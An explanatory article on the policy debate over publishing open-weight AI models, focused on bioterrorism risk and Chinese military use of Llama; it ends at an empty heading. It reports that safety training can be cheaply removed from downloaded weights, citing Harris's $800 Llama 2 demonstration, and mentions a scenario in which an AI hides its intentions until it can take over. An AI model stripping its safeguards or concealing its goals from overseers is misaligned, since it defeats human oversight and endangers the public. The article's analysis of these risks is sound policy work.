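# Terrorists and Hostile States in the Debate over Releasing Open-Weight AI Models

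## What open weights are and how the argument over releasing them began

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Examples include Llama, from the American company Meta, and R1 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. People who oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models argue that terrorists might use them to help make biological weapons, and that a hostile state, usually identified as China, might build on American models. Advocates of open weights dispute both arguments, and some people now cite China as a reason to publish American models.

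### A download and a service

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these dials until the system can predict text, and their settings store much of what the model has learned.

Training is the expensive part of making an AI model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors. The finished model is a file that can be downloaded. Kimi K3 consists of 2.8 trillion numbers, which Moonshot published in July 2026. The blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive.

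A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer controls. Users send it requests through an app or other software, but never hold a copy of the model. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because every request passes through its service, the developer can also screen for anything the training missed and close the accounts of people who keep trying. If someone gets around these safeguards, the developer can fix the flaw for every user on the same day.

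Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machine or on rented servers. Private data stays private, nobody else can alter or discontinue the model a product depends on, and the only running cost is computing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, uses open weights for some of its own safety research. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) acknowledges these benefits before turning to the risks.

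The downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) gives the example of a team that trains Llama on data about colleges to help applicants compare them. Fine-tuning is also possible without a download, since OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its service but keeps the weights.

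### What a developer gives up on release day

Both arguments against release start from the same three facts.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where developers usually post their models, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. A motivated person can still find a copy that someone else saved or reposted. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, partly because the files cross borders and cannot be recalled.

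Nobody can monitor a copy on a private machine, either. AISI points out that screening requests and banning users both depend on controlling access to the model, and the developer gives up that control at release. Many people use open-weight models through commercial hosts, which can monitor their own traffic. Seven hosts offered Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. But someone who wants to hide what they are doing can run the model on their own machine instead.

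A model's trained refusals sit in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals out, often easily. Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. When AISI tested two recent Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks, safeguards barely hindered them. The most promising remedy so far is data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits filtering with preventing hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

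Attackers still get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, though the rate has been falling. But the developer of a closed model can still notice and respond, and most proposals for governing AI assume that somebody can. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark argues that AI policy mostly presumes a small number of companies that a government can pressure, and that this presumption no longer holds once there is a strong open-weight model. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, so he has a stake in the debate. In the same passage, he predicts that open release will bring a boom in entrepreneurship, along with harms nobody has foreseen.

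### Open weights are rarely open source

Meta called Llama 2 "open source", and many people use that term interchangeably with "open weights". In software, open source means that the licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code for any purpose. An AI model that fully met this standard would come with its training code and enough information about its training data for outsiders to study how the developer made it.

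Hardly any prominent model meets the definition of open source AI drawn up by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none included the data recipe it requires. Licences fall short as well. Meta attaches restrictive conditions to Llama. Moonshot requires any company that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. To its credit, as Willison notes, Moonshot calls the model "open weight", not open source.

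The missing training data is a serious loss for scientists who want to know what went into a model, but it does little to hinder misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and retrain the model. Licence terms are also a weak barrier. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

### The leak that started the argument

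The political dispute began with a leak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. Within days somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread across file-sharing networks. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public. Chris Meserole, who directed AI research at the Brookings Institution, thought Meta had ended up in the worst possible position, with a model still fairly closed to ordinary people but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Clark was already warning of a "race to the bottom". Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) recorded that Meta carried on with open research regardless.

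In June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They complained that LLaMA was now available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight", and that Meta seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment before releasing it. One of their examples was a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, which LLaMA wrote and ChatGPT refused to write.

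Despite their tone, the senators accepted that outside experts can find and fix flaws in an open model, and that closed development might entrench a few large firms. But they argued that, "at least at this stage", a company can update and control a centralised model when abuse appears. The harms they listed were spam, fraud, malware, harassment and obscene material; they did not list biological weapons or China. Six weeks later Meta (2023) released Llama 2, the successor to its leaked model, free for research and commercial use.

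### Two adversaries with different means

In this debate, "terrorist" usually means a small group or one person without a laboratory programme or much money. Such a group cannot train a capable model and is unlikely to be able to steal one from a well-defended company, but it can download an open-weight one. The fear is that the model would provide uplift, which is the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful that comes from using AI. For example, if beginners with a chatbot get further on a difficult laboratory task than beginners with only a search engine, the difference is uplift.

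A model that is free to download still costs money to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends a system of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips on which large models run. Most small groups could not afford to buy such a system, but they could rent time on someone else's hardware or use a smaller, weaker model that runs on an ordinary computer.

Hostile states can have more resources than terrorists. China, for example, has AI companies, intelligence services and a great deal of computing power, though less than its laboratories want. Since 2022 American export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes to a foreign country or person, have restricted those laboratories' access to advanced AI chips. A state's spies can also try to steal the weights of a foreign model that has not been published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that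 AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, although it identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. A state's companies can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a company might put a million questions to a rival's chatbot and train its own model on the answers.

Removable safeguards therefore matter most in the terrorist case, where a refusal or a closed account might be the only obstacle. A state has less reason to care about refusals. A download gives it a finished model that its engineers can adapt for a ministry or an army, and that the US government cannot take back if relations get worse.

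The main events, in order:

- **March 2023:** Copies of Meta's first LLaMA weights spread beyond the researchers whom Meta had approved.
- **July 2023:** Meta releases Llama 2 for research and commercial use.
- **July 2024:** Meta releases Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters.
- **November 2024:** Reuters reports that researchers with ties to China's military built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model.
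- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, which matches OpenAI's closed o1 model on a number of tests.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.

### How far behind open-weight models are

What terrorists or hostile states could gain from open-weight models depends on how good the best ones are. As of early December 2026, the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed models in general ability, and the best American open-weight models are about six months behind.

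These figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka took its score on a common index and found the first publicly available closed model that had reached it. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

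The gap between open and closed models has varied without much of a trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Release-day figures understate the usual lag, because an open model falls further behind each day until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 93 days behind a month after its release. An average over time is probably a fairer measure. In spring 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. Its 2025 estimate was about a year, so the gap shrank on that index. These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so open models are further behind the strongest models in existence.

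On hacking, the open-weight models look somewhat weaker. AISI found in July that the best of them lagged closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch's Alexander Barry estimated a slightly longer lag for a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A joint British and American government evaluation over the summer found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to do well on popular tests. If so, the general indexes make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

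None of these figures measures the gap in biology. AISI tested only hacking skills and warned against drawing inferences about anything else, while the general indexes combine many abilities into one score. A model that is three months behind on average could answer questions about pathogens as well as the frontier models do, or much worse.

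## The bioterrorism case against release

The bioterrorism argument applies to any published model that is good enough at biology to help an amateur, even if better closed models exist by then. It has five premises:

1. Some people want to kill as many others as possible.
2. Lack of skill stops most of them from doing it with a disease.
3. A capable enough AI model can supply much of that skill.
4. Anyone who downloads such a model can use it without refusals or monitoring.
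5. Defences against a pandemic arrive too late to prevent most of the deaths.

If all five hold, publishing the weights of such a model makes a human-caused pandemic more likely. Whether the developer should withhold the weights is partly a question of values, because it requires weighing the added deaths against what people would gain from the release.

The premises are empirical, but some are much easier to check than others. The premise about downloads is close to settled, except for models whose developers filtered the dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers can measure uplift in a laboratory, but they cannot run an experiment on how many people would try to start a pandemic, so they have to estimate that number from a short list of past attacks and a good deal of guesswork.

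### Motive and skill

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets out most of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, which rarely occur in the same person. Somebody who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the scientist's abilities.

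He does list exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei's explanation is that even these people could not make or obtain one. That explanation may be incomplete, because Ivins worked with pathogens for a living and may not have wanted an epidemic. If so, lack of motive also protects people, and AI does not weaken that protection.

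Amodei considers a version of this the best objection to his view. A biological attack might infect the attacker, and it is hard to aim at particular people. It could also take months of patient work, which does not suit most disturbed individuals even with an AI to guide them. He replies that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". Ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, can be very patient, and it takes only one person who wants to kill millions and is able to act on it. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the risk that builds up across millions of people over a few years.

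The dispute over skill is about how much a model adds to what a search engine provides. Amodei says that the genomes of dangerous pathogens are freely available, but that certain key steps and a lot of practical know-how are not. He compares the model to technical support, with someone of average ability repeatedly describing what went wrong and receiving suggestions over weeks or months. By mid-2025, he writes, Anthropic's measurements indicated that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Because Anthropic sells closed models, independent experiments with beginners matter a good deal.

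Most of this applies to closed models too, and Amodei's essay is largely about AI that people rent. Amodei accepts that users can trick any model past its trained refusals, so Anthropic also runs a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons. On some models it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. But a person running a downloaded model can leave such a program out. The case against publishing weights therefore depends on how well the screening on closed models works, because keeping the weights private prevents less harm if determined users regularly get past that screening as well.

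### The Senate forum of September 2023

Three months after the senators' letter to Meta, Llama came up again in the Senate, this time over biological weapons. On 13 September, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer brought together more than 20 technology executives and advocates to discuss AI, and more than two-thirds of the Senate attended. Most of the session was closed to the press, so what is publicly known comes mainly from people who talked to reporters afterwards.

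Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told a meeting attended by senators and Mark Zuckerberg that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work. He said the model had then answered their prompts with instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. This account comes from the Washington Post, reprinted in the Press Herald (2023), and relies on two unnamed people for Zuckerberg's reply. Others in the room, including two senators, later said that the weapon was anthrax and that Zuckerberg had mentioned YouTube as a place to find a guide. Harris answered that YouTube had no such guides, and that Llama 2 gave more detail than they would anyway. One of the senators said the meeting then moved straight to the next speaker.

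Benzinga's 2024 article *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, which retells a Politico story, adds that Zuckerberg found the information with a quick Google search and that the room burst out laughing. The people who described the exchange in 2023 mentioned neither detail, so both are doubtful. The accounts agree on what each man claimed.

Harris had good evidence that Llama 2's safeguards were cheap to remove, but much weaker evidence that its anthrax instructions would work, since none of the accounts mentions a biologist checking them. Amodei, whose company Anthropic had a stronger model than Llama 2, had told Congress earlier that summer that AI could fill in only some of the steps towards a biological weapon, and those unreliably. He expected that to change within two or three years. Anthrax also does not spread from person to person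 as flu does, so even perfect instructions would not have shown that Llama 2 could help to cause a pandemic.

Zuckerberg's reply concerned marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what search engines, books, closed models and already published models make possible. He was probably right about Llama 2, or close to it. But the bioterrorism case is about models that can look at a failed experiment and suggest what to try next, which a web page cannot do.

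Zuckerberg did not mention biological weapons in his prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). He said that Meta was working with cloud companies to add filters to the systems that "most people will actually use", but a terrorist would have good reason to use a system without them. Zuckerberg also said that Meta would reconsider open release if its models came close to superintelligence. The danger that Harris described would arise much sooner, with a model that could teach biology competently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a position between Harris's and Zuckerberg's. He told reporters that some future models might be unsuitable for open release and that companies would have to evaluate them as they went.

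### Attack and defence

Some advocates of open weights reply that defenders will have AI too. Zuckerberg argued in a July 2024 essay that governments with more computing power could keep less sophisticated attackers in check. Andrea Miotti, the executive director of the campaign group Control AI, told Time that month that this ignored an imbalance between attack and defence, because an attacker "needs only to get lucky once" while defenders have to succeed every time. Miotti added that a virus can kill within days, while a treatment may take years to deploy.

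The point about luck is separate and depends on how many groups try and how likely each is to succeed. Suppose ten groups a year make a serious attempt, and each has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10% a year. If each group's chance is 1 in 10,000, the total falls to about 0.1%. Both sets of numbers are invented, but they show why the dispute about motive matters so much, since defenders can rely on luck for a long time if hardly anyone tries.

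Speed is the more serious problem, and Amodei focuses on it in a statement on open weights that Anthropic published in July 2026. He worries that capable models could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to accelerate COVID vaccines. It was a triumph by most standards, with vaccines in use within a year of the virus's discovery, but COVID still killed millions of people. AI might design the next vaccine faster, but people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it. In the January essay, Amodei argues that pathogens spread on their own, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across large populations. He is more hopeful about hacking, where defence has at least some chance of keeping up.

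Miotti presents the imbalance as fact, while Amodei raises it as a worry and wants pre-release testing to determine whether a given model would favour attackers. Amodei also thinks that better air disinfection and faster vaccines could eventually shift the balance, though he would not count on it soon.

Companies that make genetic material to order can also help prevent an attack by checking orders for dangerous sequences. When Amodei wrote his essay, no federal rule required American companies to do this. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Mandatory screening would make an attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI. Amodei supports it, but as an addition to safeguards on models.

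### Ryan Greenblatt's estimate

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological or similar weapons. Soon after the release, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated numerically the danger of publishing the weights of models that really could do this, compared with a world where all such models stayed closed and had good safeguards against weapons requests.

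He estimated roughly 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation. This is an average over everything that might happen. Most years would have no pandemic, but in a rare year one would kill millions.

Most of the estimate comes from multiplying a small probability by a very large number of deaths. Greenblatt took COVID's toll as about 30 million, and thought that releasing such models would make a pandemic of that kind likelier by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points each year. At exactly 0.1 points, the expected cost is 30,000,000 × 0.001, or 30,000 deaths a year. The total rises and falls in proportion to the probability:

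| Added chance of a COVID-scale pandemic each year | Expected extra deaths each year |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 3,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 30,000 |
| 0.33 percentage points | about 100,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 300,000 |

COVID-scale pandemics alone would therefore account for Greenblatt's full 100,000 only if the added chance of one were about a third of a percentage point. He does not itemise the rest, but he says the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the expected total. One well-publicised attack might also inspire others, as has happened with mass shootings.

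Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One reader objected that terrorists already ignore plenty of cheap ways to do enormous damage. The security expert Bruce Schneier once held a contest for such ideas, and terrorists do not seem to be using them. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of potential bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially. But he thought it was hard to confidently rule out a few slightly competent attempts, which would be enough to justify a probability as low as his.

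*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

An increase of 1.2 percentage points is about twelve times Greenblatt's figure, but it refers to a much smaller disaster. If each of these epidemics killed 100,000 people, the increase would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. If each were as bad as COVID, it would add 360,000. The size of the epidemic therefore matters as much as its probability, and there is even less evidence about the size. The experts were also judging the effect of AI's abilities in general, while Greenblatt was judging the effect of publishing weights.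 In a later exercise, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing the results of a laboratory trial.

Two of Greenblatt's assumptions raise his total. The first is that closed models have safeguards good enough to prevent most of the harm. The second is that nobody has already released a similar model. Once one such model is available to download, a second adds much less risk.

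### Accepting the danger without campaigning against release

Several people who take the danger seriously do not oppose open weights. Amodei writes in the July statement that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He asks instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, so 100,000 deaths a year would equal a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that loss, open weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models as closed services. He doubts that they would, so he would consider the release harmful if bioterrorism were the only large danger from AI.

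But he is more worried about loss of control, in which AI systems able to do all human intellectual work take power away from people. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps a fifth of humanity on average. Open weights could reduce that danger, because researchers outside the AI companies can retrain a downloaded model however they like and study its internal workings, and the public gets a better idea of what AI can do.

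On those figures, a small benefit would be enough to offset the harm. A fifth of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A release that reduced this by one part in 16,000 would prevent 100,000 expected deaths, as many as Greenblatt thinks bioterrorists would cause in a year.

He still does not campaign for release, because the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain, and he thinks a company that published such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. He also does not campaign against it, because open weights are popular and he sees little sense in a hard fight to stop something that probably does more good than harm. His view would probably change for models that made AI research advance about one and a half times as fast, or that could replicate and survive without human help. He also expects the biological danger to become much greater once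 models can speed up research into new weapons.

The weak point in Greenblatt's argument is the supposed benefit to safety research. One critic looked for safety researchers using the full-size weights of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and found very few. Researchers mostly used much smaller models, which will take longer to become dangerous and whose developers can filter out virology without losing many customers. If that pattern continues, releasing only smaller models could provide most of the research benefit. The argument is also weak for people who think an AI takeover is far-fetched, because they would be weighing the same bioterrorism deaths against a much smaller benefit.

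### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

The blogger Scott Alexander also declines to fight open weights, though his reasons are more political. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he predicts that they will probably be unsustainable in the long run, but he would rather wait for that to become obvious than push for a ban now.

Alexander thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but is eager to act after they happen, and cites 9/11 and COVID. He argues that because people who warn about AI have limited political capital, they should demand early action only where the first warning would come too late. He believes an AI takeover is such a case, because a clever enough AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Criminal hacking is not, because the government would step in after hackers had done billions of dollars of damage.

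Bioterrorism scares Alexander more, but terrorists' poor record with it reassures him. In the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents, the median number of deaths is zero. The list also leaves out people whom the police caught before they released anything. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not scale up to mass killing. Alexander expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Somebody who mails anthrax to strangers might then kill two people instead of one. He predicts that the government would panic at that point and "ban everything".

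Alexander also gives what he considers the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The first AI-assisted attack could then be enormous. He acknowledges this risk, but thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as it makes them deadlier, which would produce some small ones early on. Even if it does not, he expects the damage from hacking alone to get the government's attention.

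The record of failed attacks is reassuring about the typical terrorist, but the median outcome is a poor guide to the worst case. If one attack in a hundred killed ten million people and the rest killed nobody, the median death toll would still be zero. Greenblatt's estimate depends almost entirely on rare, catastrophic attacks of this kind.

The harm also might not grow in small steps. Alexander's example involves anthrax, where twice the skill could plausibly mean twice the deaths. With a contagious disease, a group might fail completely until it had just enough skill, and the disease could then spread around the world from its first successful attack.

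The hardest problem with waiting for a small attack before banning new releases is that the ban would leave every model already published in circulation. Waiting is safe only if that attack comes before anyone has published a model that could help with a much larger one.

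## The case that open weights strengthen China

An American model could save China money and time and give it the results of computing power that it cannot freely buy, though China does not need one for basic expertise.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024). American export controls barred Nvidia from selling those chips to China, but once Meta had published the weights, Chinese engineers could download them like anyone else. Opponents of release object that an American company pays for the training while a rival state gets the result free. That state's army and police can adapt the model to their own work, and its companies can use it to train other models.

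*China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the case most carefully. Each big increase in the scale of AI models takes about two years, because companies have to design, make and connect a new generation of chips. Export controls should make each increase harder for Chinese laboratories to match. America's lead in chips should therefore turn into a growing lead in models, unless an American company publishes its best weights and lets China "leap-frog to the state of the art overnight". The foundation was worried that Meta had committed itself to publishing models much stronger than the Llama models of 2024, which did not worry it very much.

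This argument combines three possible harms, and people often use evidence of one as if it were evidence of all three:

- **Direct military use:** the Chinese army or police run an American model, usually after fine-tuning it.
- **Faster catch-up:** Chinese companies use an American model to build better models of their own.
- **Loss of the American lead:** the United States no longer has AI abilities that China lacks.

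China's army could build a useful tool on an old American model without narrowing the gap between China and the United States. Chinese companies could gain ground partly because of Llama while the best closed American models stayed ahead. The United States could also lose its lead to Chinese engineers who had never used an American model.

### ChatBIT

The best-known case of military use is the chatbot ChatBIT. Reuters revealed it on 1 November 2024 in an investigation by Pomfret and Pang, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Six Chinese researchers had described the tool in a paper earlier that year. Some worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and others at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

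The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue. It was meant to gather and process intelligence and to give reliable information to people making operational decisions. The researchers hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

ChatBIT performed less well than the reporting on it suggests. Pomfret and Pang wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, which could easily be read to mean that ChatBIT nearly matched GPT-4. Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published a more detailed account the same day, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024). Cheung explains that the researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another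 chatbot built on Llama, and that the 90% figure was a claim about Vicuna.

ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which score how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A model fine-tuned on military dialogue would probably score well on military questions by this standard even if its reasoning had not improved. In one example, the researchers asked both models about the United States Army Research Laboratory. ChatBIT correctly described the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. Answering such questions is useful in a reference tool but much less demanding than planning a battle.

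Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions of tokens go into a model's original training, and fine-tuning needs far less data. Meta had already paid for the original training, and avoiding that expense is a main attraction of starting from somebody else's weights.

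The sources are also unclear about which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but date it to February 2023, when Meta announced the first LLaMA. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes another version of the Reuters story, which mentions only "an earlier Llama 13B". Cheung also names Llama 2, but cites the paper that introduced the first LLaMA and says the model was trained on one trillion tokens, whereas Mowshowitz gives 1.8 trillion for Llama 2.

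These details fit the first LLaMA better. If ChatBIT was built on that model, it is weaker evidence against Meta's later releases than it seems, because Meta had offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers before somebody leaked it. ChatBIT would still show that a military can use weights once they are publicly available, but keeping Llama 2 closed would not have prevented that use.

Nobody has shown that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. The researchers did not say whether it had, and Reuters could not confirm the tool's capabilities and got no reply from China's defence ministry. Cheung reports that the researchers considered ChatBIT ready for military question answering and operational support, but developers often think that about their own prototypes. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the PLA already had a Llama-based model "deployed", which is a stronger claim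 than Reuters or Cheung made.

### Radar jamming, war games and police reports

Cheung also found Chinese researchers adapting Llama for other security work, including at two large state-owned arms companies. At the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, researchers tested Llama 2 as part of a system for jamming enemy radar. Llama chose the overall settings, while a second program, trained by trial and error, made rapid adjustments as the enemy manoeuvred. In a simulation, adding Llama raised the system's score by about 25–31%. At China North Industries Group, which is under American sanctions, researchers explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated troops in war games.

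Researchers in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, also studied how such models could help police by pulling important details out of reports, summarising incidents and sorting them so that officers could respond to the most urgent. It is unclear how far this work had got. Cheung describes it as under study, while Reuters described a June 2024 paper on "intelligence policing" as if police had already used Llama to process data.

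All of this comes from research papers, and a better score in a simulation does not mean an aircraft could jam a real radar. But the range of projects suggests that Llama was convenient for Chinese security researchers. They could adapt it cheaply with low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of new numbers to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. They could also use secret material, because they could run a downloaded model without sending data to outsiders. Cheung lists classified documents among their sources of training data.

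Even if Llama was convenient for the PLA, the PLA may not have needed it. A newsletter article, China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, describes a Chinese military language model, launched in 2023, that PLA units were already using for planning and intelligence analysis. By October 2025, Cheung and Lau, in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, had found procurement documents showing the PLA adopting Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Some PLA institutions doubted that DeepSeek would be very useful, but their doubts gave them no obvious reason to return to an older Llama model.

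### Meta's response

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the company's acceptable use policy, which bans military uses, espionage and weapons development. In a longer statement to Gizmodo for *Open Source Bites Back*, Meta called the alleged role of one outdated version of Llama "irrelevant" because China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in technology. Meta added that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones, or faster.

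Meta had a good point about ChatBIT itself. A commentary in Just Security, an online law and security policy journal, likewise argued that Llama 1 was "ancient by AI standards" and that China had several models of its own that were at least as good as American ones. But Meta's reply is a much weaker defense of its later releases, because Llama 3.1 was only a few months old at the time and the same researchers could download it just as easily. China can also still benefit from a free model while spending a trillion dollars on technology, so its spending does not settle whether open weights help it.

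Days after the Reuters story, Meta opened Llama to American government agencies and contractors working on defence and national security. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. He wrote that Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could make repairs faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. In September 2025, Meta announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that it was extending the offer to key American allies.

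Fortune (2024) called the timing of Clegg's announcement "slightly awkward", and Transformer, in *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, called the announcement an attempt to distract from the Reuters story. A wish to distract may explain the date, but it probably doesn't explain the policy, because some of the 14 partners already had projects under way that would have been hard to arrange in a few days.

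### Can a licence bind a foreign army?

For a while, Meta's ban on military use of Llama restrained the American defence industry more than the Chinese army, because the American contractors needed Meta's permission and the PLA researchers had gone ahead without it.

This is not very surprising, because a licence works on people who fear a lawsuit or want to keep doing business with the licensor. Lockheed Martin has good reasons to comply, but a PLA research institute has hardly any. Meta cannot take the weights back, and suing would help only if a court could enforce its ruling against part of the Chinese armed forces.

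Transformer found no public case of Meta enforcing Llama's terms, and Meta did not answer when asked how it enforced them and how often. Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers". International rules do not make up for this, according to RSIS (2025), a graduate school of international studies in Singapore. It complained that international forums on AI had paid too little attention to military uses of open models.

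The ban might still discourage a Chinese company with a large foreign business from openly selling Llama-based tools to the PLA, and it lets Meta say truthfully that it did not approve of ChatBIT. But it does not make publishing the weights any safer against a determined army. Meta seems to have stopped relying on the ban. Willison welcomed its 2026 model Muse Glimmer partly because Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. Apache 2.0 does not ban military use.

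### Helping Chinese developers catch up

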